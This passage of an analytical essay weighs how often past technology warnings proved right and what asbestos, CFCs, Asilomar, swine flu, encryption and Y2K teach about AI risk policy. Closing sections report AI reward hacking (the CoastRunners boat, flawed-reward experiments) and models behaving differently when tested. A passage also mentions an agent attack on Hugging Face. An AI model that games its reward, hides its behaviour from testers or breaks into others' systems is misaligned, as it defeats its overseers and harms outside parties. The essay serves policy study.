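| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | Mobile phones |
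| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or wildlife are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm but no authority acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic overlooked another danger from the same source | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
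| False positive | 4 | The case meets both parts of the definition | Saccharin |

Hansen and colleagues concluded in 2007 that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. This strong conclusion depends heavily on how they sorted the other 84 cases.

### Are the real risks real?

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) wrote in *Regulatory False Positives* that the count was an excellent idea but poorly executed. He objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and had taken an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. They had also accepted claimed statistical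 associations as established causes. Cox argued that even a non-existent risk can pass as real under such criteria, which might be why the search found so few false positives.

Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that reading the scientific literature is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They answer that they have described their method openly enough for others to repeat it, and that they feel confident in the main finding because there are so many cases. The first answer is fair, but the second does not address Cox's point, because a large sample reduces random error without correcting for a criterion that is consistently too lenient.

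Still, Cox's objection is probably not enough to overturn the result. The 28 "real risks" include destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, PCBs, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Critics of regulation had listed all of these as needless alarms, which suggests that their lists were unreliable.

The 32 unresolved cases matter more. Establishing that something is harmless is very hard, and the chapter itself mentions that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Under the two-part definition, every case without evidence of harmlessness counts against the critics. Suppose that authorities had acted in all 32 cases. If half of the suspected hazards are harmless, there would be 20 false positives out of 88 cases, or 23 percent. If all of them are harmless, there would be 36, or 41 percent.

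The definition also covers only the critics' objection to regulating imaginary risks, and not their objection to regulating minor ones heavily. Under it, a ruinously expensive rule against a tiny hazard would not count as a false positive, because the hazard exists. In the case of acid rain, a US government assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, while most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered. That is enough to make the risk real, but it does not settle how much a government should have spent on reducing it.

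The Scientific Alliance, a British critic of precautionary regulation, complained in an essay on Cambridge Network that the definition leaves out every scare that campaigners kept going without getting a rule passed. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism is an obvious example. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but the scare does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The essay says that Hansen and Tickner considered the MMR question unresolved, but they list it as an unregulated alarm and report that large studies found no link. Excluding such cases makes sense when studying whether precaution produces bad regulation, but it means the figure cannot be used to measure how often warnings are right.

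Hansen and Tickner's own explanations for the small number of false positives point to a further problem with the 2007 conclusion. One explanation is that regulators already try hard to avoid false positives. Courts review their decisions, cost-benefit analysis slows them down, and industries threaten to challenge them. (Another is that companies deliberately spread doubt about real hazards and then complain of over-regulation.) If regulators are this cautious, the four false positives occurred under a system that demands strong evidence. A government that acted on much weaker evidence should expect more.

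### Why 58 percent and 4 in 88 can both be true

Mazur calculated the share of public alarms that were valid. Hansen and colleagues calculated the share of alleged regulatory mistakes that were confirmed. These fractions measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Suppose that 58 of 100 public alarms concern real hazards and the other 42 are unfounded. Governments regulate in response to 40 of the real hazards and 8 of the unfounded ones. Decades later, scientists are highly confident that 4 of those 8 posed no danger, but they still dispute the other 4. Critics, meanwhile, list 88 needless scares, made up of all 48 regulated cases and 40 of the rest. Mazur's method would give 58 percent valid, and the method of Hansen and colleagues would give 4 false positives in 88. Neither method would show that 8 of the 48 regulations, or 17 percent, were aimed at hazards that did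 not exist, which is the figure a government would most want when deciding how readily to regulate.

The two groups also disagree about particular cases. Hansen and Tickner's list cites Mazur for seven of the alleged false positives, and they accepted none of the seven as false positives. They consider some of the cases unresolved, including the cranberry alarm, which the review in Resources calls false. They class two others, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If both are among Mazur's 13 invalid warnings and he had also classed them as real, his rate would have been 65 percent.

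A third count, by people who reject mainstream climate science, found no accurate warnings. In *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), an unpublished manuscript written with Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green looked for past alarms that resembled the one about climate change. Each had to forecast that human effects on the physical environment would cause a human catastrophe, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. Of 71 suggested alarms, 26 met these conditions. Green judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate and that government action had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. He predicted the same outcome for the alarm over global warming.

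If Mazur's rate held for alarms of this kind, the chance of 26 false ones in a row would be less than one in a billion. The cases must have been selected or coded very differently. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew something about, including radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the warning about radon as wrong in direction, as though the gas saved lives. Gelman, who had worked on home radon for years, understood that it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner also list it as a real risk. Coders can thus disagree about whether a warning was a false alarm, and in a sample of 26 or 31, a few such disagreements change the rate considerably.

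### When a doubtful warning deserves action

A government does not need to know that a warning is right before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is right, *L* the loss that action would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Ignoring the warning costs *pL* on average, and acting on it costs *C*. Action is therefore worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

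Under the cost-loss rule, if warnings are right 58 percent of the time, the rate Mazur found, a government should act on one whenever each dollar spent would save more than $1.72 if the warning proved right. That threshold would change with Mazur's markers, such as whether a warning came from recognised research. Suppose that warnings from recognised research are right 80 percent of the time and others 35 percent, figures invented to fit his finding of a more than twofold difference. The threshold would then be $1.25 for warnings from recognised research and $2.86 for the others.

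The same rule applies to the worked example if *L* counts only what a government saves by acting now instead of later. Acting now cost 10, and a late but successful response to a serious problem cost 35, so acting now is better when *p* exceeds 10/35, or 29 percent. If early action also destroys benefits worth 5 whenever the problem is harmless, the break-even point rises to about 38 percent. Both percentages are below the bottom of the range around Mazur's rate. If an AI warning were as likely to be right as his 31 alarms, acting at once would be the better choice in that example, even with no danger of being too late.

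But Mazur's "valid" means only that the hazard was real, not that it was severe or that anyone knew how to reduce it. If the remedy has an even chance of working, the loss at stake must be twice as large to justify acting, or $3.44 for each dollar spent at his rate of valid warnings. At those odds, a measure that costs most of what it might save fails the test however reliable the warning is.

A poor record of warnings is no reason to ignore them when the precautions are small compared with the harm they could prevent. In 2003, 76 percent of tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms, according to *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how forecasters measure their accuracy. Sheltering in a cellar is still sensible, because half an hour there is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught by a tornado. By the same reasoning, a 5 percent chance that a warning is right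 justifies any measure that would prevent harm worth more than 20 times its cost. Showing that most alarms about technology were false is therefore not enough to show that governments should have ignored them, because that also depends on the size of the stakes.

So a false positive was not necessarily a bad decision. Hansen and Tickner, for example, don't consider the swine flu vaccination an obvious overreaction, given what scientists knew in 1976 and how many people might have died.

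False alarms may have a further cost, if people stop listening. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where false alarms have been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. *False alarms and close calls* questions the conventional belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond, and it also argues that the official statistics miscount them. The casualty figures are still a good reason to put something in the calculation for lost trust. If each false alarm costs an extra *K*, a government should act only when

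*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*.

Consider a warning that costs 1 to act on and, if right, allows a loss of 10 to be avoided. If a false alarm would cause no loss of trust, acting is justified when the warning has at least a 10 percent chance of being right. If the loss of trust, *K*, would be 2, the chance must be at least 25 percent. For AI, *K* could be substantial, because an expensive rule against a danger that never appeared would presumably discredit the people who warned of it.

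The rule is much less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is a million times *C*, a probability of just over one in a million is enough to justify acting. The calculation then depends almost entirely on how likely the warning is to be right, and nobody can tell from 31 cases, or from 88, whether a new kind of warning has one chance in a million or one in a hundred.

### How far the record applies to AI

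Most of the hazards in these counts are chemicals, foods, drugs or sources of radiation, which scientists can go on testing for decades. Saccharin is the same compound today as it was in 1977, when people worried about it, and researchers eventually learned that it causes bladder cancer in rats but not in people. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so researchers often never clearly establish whether a warning about it was right, and its successor may be safer or more dangerous. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, which chemicals do not.

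Mazur's best marker, the source of a warning, is also harder to apply to AI. He compared warnings from scientists at recognised institutions with those from officials and citizen advocates. Much of the important research on AI risk comes from companies that sell AI, which fit neither group well. A company has the best access to its own systems, but it has reasons to exaggerate their power or play down their faults. AI warnings also rarely appear in isolation, because several new ones come out every month.

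Famous cases are over-represented in all these lists. Lawless catalogued issues that had become public controversies, and the 88 accusations come from writers who wanted striking examples. The lists omit alarms that people forgot within a week, most of which were probably false, and this makes warnings look more reliable than they are. They also omit faults that engineers noticed and fixed before any journalist heard of them. Most of those were real, so omitting them has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

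Verdicts on warnings also depend on when they are made. Mazur chose old cases because opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote in 1977, so a count made then would have had a different result. Most warnings about today's AI systems are only a few years old. Hindsight can mislead even after decades, because a successful response prevents the harm that would have shown the warning was sound. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to reduce nitrite in meat, and by the late 1990s cured meat contained about a fifth as much of it as 20 years earlier. One book on the critics' side lists nitrites in meat among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but if few people were harmed after the order, the alarm may have been unfounded or the order may have worked.

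Warnings of unprecedented catastrophe are the hardest to judge from the record. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record that the warning was right. Every past extinction warning we can examine is therefore either false or undecided, and that would be true whether the risks had been negligible or large. The failure of these warnings is very weak evidence against the next one, and it is no evidence for it.

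Gelman has long thought that people can learn about improbable disasters from lesser events that resemble their early stages, as long as the extrapolation is an explicit part of the model. He did object to comparing climate change with radon or power lines, because the harm those two can do is clearly limited. Applying his approach to AI would mean estimating how often an agent that escapes from a test goes on to attack someone, and how often such an attack does lasting damage. A general rate of how often warnings about technology have been right can't replace those estimates.

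There are also few precedents for acting far ahead of a danger. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 possible cases in which people had tried to deal with a severe and complex problem a decade or more in advance, with little scientific support and no way to check their progress. A researcher spent about half an hour on each and found no clear example, though six seemed worth a closer look. These included Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

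The cases differed most from the survey's description of AI risk in how much feedback people had while they worked on the problem. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. The Swiss, for instance, planned their mountain defences while watching other countries fight. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case people working on AI risk will get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception. The events of 2026 favour the first explanation for the agents companies use now, since OpenAI had weeks of signs to learn from before the attack on Hugging Face. Those events are much weaker evidence about future systems that could hide what they do.

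## What happened when warnings were heeded or ignored?

Counting old warnings gives a rough idea of how often they were right, but individual cases better show the harm done by ignoring a sound warning or acting on a false one. The six cases below are all famous, so they are not a reliable guide to how often each outcome occurs.

### Asbestos

Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. The first warning came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. She reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. David Gee and Morris Greenberg, who tell the story in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), write that officials ignored her report even though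 nobody had refuted it.

Early warnings about asbestos came when the problem was still small and would have been easy to investigate. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. A government inquiry heard about the case in 1906, the same year that a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The inquiry did not check the man's story or examine the other workers at his factory, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

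Britain first regulated asbestos dust in 1931. By then a study of 363 workers had found asbestosis, a lung disease, in a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those with at least 20 years in the job. The new rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can develop after just a few months' exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, but European asbestos imports did not peak until the mid-1970s. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain and the EU followed within two years.

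Gee and Greenberg cite estimates of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over the following 35 years. A Dutch estimate is more useful for judging the effect of delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and the estimate put the number of victims between 1969 and 2030 at 52,600. A ban in 1965, just after experts had accepted the evidence that asbestos causes mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

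Nearly two-thirds of that toll therefore came from delay after the experts had agreed. The Dutch figures are hard to reconcile with premise 3, which assumes that governments will respond in time once a problem is plainly serious. They are compatible with the view that governments should wait for good evidence.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

When chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930, the compounds seemed almost ideal because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. Companies came to use them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

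Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the harm from CFCs was still only a prediction, but the industry was already making several hundred thousand tonnes of them a year. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. This first step was cheap because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants. Sprays accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, so the bans mattered. Progress then stalled, and growing use in refrigeration, foams and electronics gradually cancelled out the gain.

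In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had shown conclusively that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss. As the evidence improved and substitutes appeared, governments tightened the treaty, and by 1996 the developed countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs.

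People often call the response to CFCs a success for early action, and compared with the response to asbestos it was. But CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, and a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would not recover until around 2066. In his preface to *Late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's director expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next half-century and complained that the response had come too late to stop irreversible effects.

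The CFC case also gives some support to waiting. A worldwide ban on all CFCs in 1974 would probably have failed, because refrigeration had no good substitute and the evidence was still theoretical. The countries that acted early restricted the use that was easiest to give up and left the rest until they knew more, though they then waited longer than they needed to.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

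In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria next, but decided not to after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. A year later new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study of the dangers. They conceded that nobody had established a hazard but argued that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered" (NIH, *Session I Keynote Baltimore*, 2022).

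In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with graded safety rules. The rules allowed most work to continue under precautions and ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

The Asilomar conference is usually described as a case of scientists foreseeing a danger and averting it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined this account for lessons about AI risk and found that the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked remarkably well. Every laboratory observed it, including those of scientists who disagreed with it, and companies later followed the safety rules voluntarily.

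The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the conference could not have averted them. The scientists were worried about experiments they could already do, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on anything more than five years away, so the conference was not an example of long-range foresight either. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the work was safe. MIRI, the AI research institute that published Grace's study, noted that nobody had independently checked its conclusions.

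The false alarm did little harm, though. It delayed three types of experiment by about seven months and imposed precautions that regulators relaxed as evidence of safety came in. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of releasing a dangerous organism could justify that. The precautions were also useful whether or not the danger was real, because scientists from other fields had been moving into the work without learning how to handle microbes safely, and the new rules forced them to learn.

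It is less clear that the same process would have coped with a real danger. The bacteria weakened for the safety plan were hardier than scientists believed. Grace also points out that halving the rate of escapes would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would do almost nothing about one that could end civilisation. If organisms escaped about once a month, the precaution would delay the catastrophe by about a month. Self-interest could have been a problem too. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research.

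The conditions were also unusually good. The field was small, one agency supplied most of the money and could insist on the rules, and few companies had a stake. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement harder to reach today.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died, about a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. By March, health officials had looked for the virus elsewhere in the United States and abroad and found no sign that it was spreading.

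Government advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic, whose severity was unknown, between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. Over the next five days, officials' warnings became more alarming. On 13 March David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

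Sencer and Millar (2006) remember it differently in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, writing that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of the health secretary's staff brought it up. Neustadt and Fineberg's account is more convincing on this point because they quote Sencer's memo, which lists the 450,000 American deaths of 1918–19 among its first facts.

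Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people before officials suspended them on 16 December. The pandemic never came, and by the time of the suspension doctors had noticed an unusual number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis.

The vaccine's risk was small but real. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a review of the medical literature, reports that 532 of the 1,098 Americans who developed the syndrome between October and January had recently had the vaccine. That was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in 2 million, which implies about 22 deaths among 45 million people, close to the 25 deaths reported in *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*.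 By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of nearly $3.2 billion, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, but the government had paid only 11, for a total of $36,600. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* records that the number of claims later rose to almost 4,000, with 1,000 lawsuits.

One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, had suggested a way to wait. He wanted the government to make the vaccine, but asked what evidence should lead it to store the doses instead of giving them to everyone. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Sencer then combined making the vaccine and giving it into a single decision with a two-week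 deadline, although only the manufacturers' need for eggs to grow the vaccine in was that urgent.

Rough figures show why Alexander's question mattered. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved half of them. Vaccinating 200 million people would also have caused about 100 deaths, though nobody knew that in March. If a stockpile would have saved only half as many lives because the doses arrived late, vaccinating beforehand was better if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.8 percent. If a stockpile would have saved 90 percent as many, vaccinating beforehand was better only if the chance was above 4 percent. The second threshold falls inside the range the advisers privately had in mind, so the choice depended heavily on how fast the country could deliver stored vaccine.

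The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about ten months. People would presumably have queued more eagerly during a real pandemic, but Sencer's worry about slow delivery was reasonable. Officials' failure to decide beforehand what would justify stopping is harder to defend. By October the country had gone more than seven months without another outbreak, and they had no agreed way to take that into account.

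Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious question. Officials were probably right to order the vaccine given what they knew in March, but giving it to everyone in October was much more doubtful. The government had left itself no good opportunity to reconsider.

### Encryption in the 1990s

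Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Few private citizens used it in the early 1990s, but American officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would soon be able to send messages that officials could not read. They restricted the software before the harm was widespread. Export rules generally limited software for foreign customers to short, weak keys, and the government proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. Prosecutors also used an arms export law to investigate Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released strong encryption software for free in 1991.

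The restrictions did not stop encryption from spreading. People abroad already had copies of Zimmermann's program, and foreign companies could write their own. The weak keys also made honest users less safe. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by an export-strength key in about eight days, using ordinary computers at his institute and elsewhere. Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in 1996, and the government lifted most of the export limits in 2000 after losing in court and years of industry pressure.

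In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the encryption episode to argue against restricting AI models in advance. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, which officials would have held back if their policy had succeeded. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast encryption with nuclear weapons, where controls have partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since rivals can match the leading systems within months.

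The officials were right that criminals use encryption and that police sometimes fail to read their messages. They also had a good reason to act early, because nobody can recall software once it is on the internet. But an irreversible harm justifies early action only if the action can prevent it, and export rules could not prevent this one.

Reversing the policy took most of a decade and did not remove all of its effects. Many websites kept supporting the old export-strength keys for compatibility. In 2015, 15 years after the government had given up the policy, researchers found that attackers could make browsers and servers use those keys. This is good evidence for Ball's worry about early rules that last, although in this case only the rule's technical effects lasted.

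### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out since at least the 1970s, but most organisations did nothing until the 1990s. Unusually, everyone knew exactly how long they had to fix the problem. The US Department of Commerce estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and hardly anything went wrong on 1 January 2000.

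The people who had done the Y2K repairs thought they had prevented a disaster, while others thought the repairs had wasted a fortune. The New Year would have been quiet if either group was right, so the quiet in the United States is poor evidence for either view.

Countries that prepared less for Y2K are a better test of whether the preparation was necessary. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, and neither suffered a serious breakdown. The economist John Quiggin, among others, concluded that much of the spending elsewhere had been unnecessary.

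The strength of this comparison as evidence depends on how badly a serious bug would have hurt an unprepared country. If someone initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the bug was a serious threat, and a serious bug had an 80 percent chance of causing visible chaos in Italy, a quiet New Year there should reduce the probability of a serious threat to about 17 percent. If the chance of chaos was only 30 percent, the probability should fall only to 41 percent. The 30 percent figure seems more plausible because countries that spent little often relied less on computers. They also used American and other foreign software that the suppliers had already repaired, so some of the money spent in one country protected others.

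The bug was real. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, it caused a program to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The laboratory took several months to discover the mistake.

That case suggests repairing dangerous faults in advance and leaving harmless ones until they appear. If a till prints the wrong date, the shopkeeper notices at once and somebody can mend it that week, so spending much money looking for such faults in advance was probably wasteful. Programmers' time is much better used on faults that silently produce believable wrong answers or shut down a power station. The lack of major problems in Italy is decent evidence that organisations elsewhere repaired too many harmless faults, but weak evidence that they could have left the dangerous ones alone.

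### Why the responses came late

Asbestos took so long to regulate partly because it kills slowly. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. Suppose the number of people breathing the dust doubles every ten years and the disease takes 40 years to appear. Each year's deaths then result from exposure 40 years earlier, when only a sixteenth as many people breathed the dust, so they are a sixteenth of the annual deaths that current exposure will eventually cause. A ban would not reduce the death rate for another 40 years.

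A long delay also makes it easy to believe that the danger has passed. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that factories were now trying to control the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Companies and officials repeated this for decades. Dust levels had fallen each time, but nobody could know whether the new level was safe until another 20 to 40 years had passed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

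Healthy survivors also gave false comfort. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and came to the annual pensioners' party, a group that excluded anyone who had died. Deane had warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive in it.

Asbestos victims were scattered and had little power. Many had handled asbestos on building sites or lived near a factory, so researchers who studied only factory workers missed them. Smoking made it harder to prove what had caused any one case of lung cancer. The manufacturers, by contrast, were few and knew exactly what a ban would cost them. Profits at Turner Brothers, the main British firm, peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while it paid the widows of workers with asbestosis around £1 a week. Its directors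 tried to suppress Doll's findings. Industry cartels also held back substitutes, although some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s.

Asbestos insulated boilers and protected buildings from fire, and these real benefits made the industry's case easier to believe. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, wrote that it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" asbestos in all circumstances, because it could save more lives than it endangered. The journal greatly underestimated the deaths from asbestos, and its doctors were not well placed to judge whether engineers could find a replacement.

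The agency's preface to *Late lessons* concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If so, the better information expected under premise 4 would not have been enough, and the asbestos industry's growing strength fits Collingridge's dilemma.

### Tobacco and the call for more evidence

Companies can also lengthen the delay on purpose. By 1950 studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved the link and promised to pay for research into it. For decades they funded scientists and publicity that made the question still seem open, long after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer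 in men. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public.

Asking for more research works as a delaying tactic because the request nearly always sounds reasonable. A company only has to keep the scientific argument going, not win it, and each extra year of sales is worth far more than the research costs.

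But many people who ask for more evidence are sincere, and some of them are right. Alexander asked for it in 1976 and turned out to be right. So did the biologist James Watson, who signed the call for a pause on recombinant DNA but soon changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar recommendations. Doll, who did as much as anyone to prove the dangers of both smoking and asbestos, criticised a 1982 television documentary about a dying asbestos worker as unscientific and emotional, but the government still tightened its rules after the broadcast.

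People who doubt a warning in good faith can also be wrong. Britain's Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. Nothing suggests that its inspectors wanted to protect the industry. They lacked evidence largely because nobody had tracked the workers' health over time, although Gee and Greenberg think this would have been possible.

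When someone says more evidence is needed, it is more useful to ask what evidence would change their mind, and whether anyone is collecting it, than to ask about their motives. Alexander wanted officials to say at what point they would change course, and the disease surveillance he needed was already under way. The tobacco companies never named a finding that would satisfy them. Anyone who asks for more evidence about AI should be able to answer both questions, and companies that ask for it while withholding their own records fail this test.

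### When waiting was cheap and when it was costly

Four features explain most of the differences between these cases: how soon harm becomes visible, whether anyone can undo it, whether there are substitutes, and how much a useful first step costs.

| Case | Delay before harm shows | Can anyone undo the harm? | Substitutes when the warning came | A useful first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 10 to 40 years | No | Few at first, many by the 1970s | Tracing workers' health: very cheap |
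| CFCs | About a decade or more | Only over many decades | Good ones for sprays, poor ones for refrigeration | Banning sprays: cheap |
| Recombinant DNA | Unknown | Not if an organism spreads | Weakened bacteria, after some work | A seven-month pause: fairly cheap |
| Swine flu | Days | No, but vaccine can limit it | None for the vaccine | Making vaccine: about $100 million |
| Encryption | Soon after criminals adopt it | Nobody can recall the software | Weaker keys, which endangered honest users | Export limits: costly and ineffective |
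| Year-2000 bug | Usually at once, sometimes months | Usually, by repairing the program | Repair after failure, for minor faults | Listing critical systems: cheap |

Waiting did the least harm with ordinary year-2000 faults, which people would notice immediately and could easily repair, and the most with asbestos, where the harm stayed hidden for decades and nobody could reverse it. Of the four features, the delay before harm becomes visible probably matters most to the view that policy can wait, because by the time a government sees the harm, decades more of it may already be unavoidable.

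Irreversibility alone is a weaker guide. It was a good reason to restrict CFCs, but it did not justify the encryption controls, which could not keep the software from spreading. Substitutes matter mainly because they make it less disruptive to act. Governments could not have banned refrigerators, but they could ban CFC sprays without taking anything important from the public.

AI problems differ in the same ways. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by OpenAI's agents within days, so an attack like that resembles a flu outbreak, whereas any harm to pupils' writing would emerge slowly, like asbestos disease. A single policy of waiting, or of acting early, would therefore suit only some of these problems.

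In the cases that went worst, the first step, collecting data on the harm, was also the easiest to justify, because it would have been worth taking even if the warning had been false. Deane wrote in 1898 that only reliable statistics of deaths would be convincing proof of injury, and that she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. A century later, the epidemiologist Julian Peto regretted that the mesothelioma epidemic still "cannot be adequately monitored".

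## How have earlier warnings about AI turned out?

People have been issuing warnings about AI for about ten years, which allows a more direct test of premise 1, that harm from AI is small now and grows with capability and deployment. Each of the four warnings below came when the problem was small or did not yet exist. The warnings about reward hacking and cyberattacks described problems that later became serious. Those about text generators and election deepfakes were largely wrong about when the harm would come or whom it would hurt.

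### Reward hacking, from a boat race to a break-in

In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) and called it "harmless and amusing" in a game. They thought it pointed to a general problem, which is that designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure.

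*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) said reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity", partly because a complicated system has more flaws to exploit. It said the problem might also become more severe once agents worked over longer periods. It acknowledged that in the simple systems of the time, reward hacking might not occur, or engineers could correct it without much harm.

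For several years the evidence was mostly odd examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called existing examples of agents tampering with their own reward "somewhat contrived" and left open whether this would matter in practice. DeepMind (2020) still used the boat as an illustration. More systematic evidence came in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), for which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities. The more capable agents often earned higher scores while doing worse at what the designers wanted. In some cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a particular level of ability.

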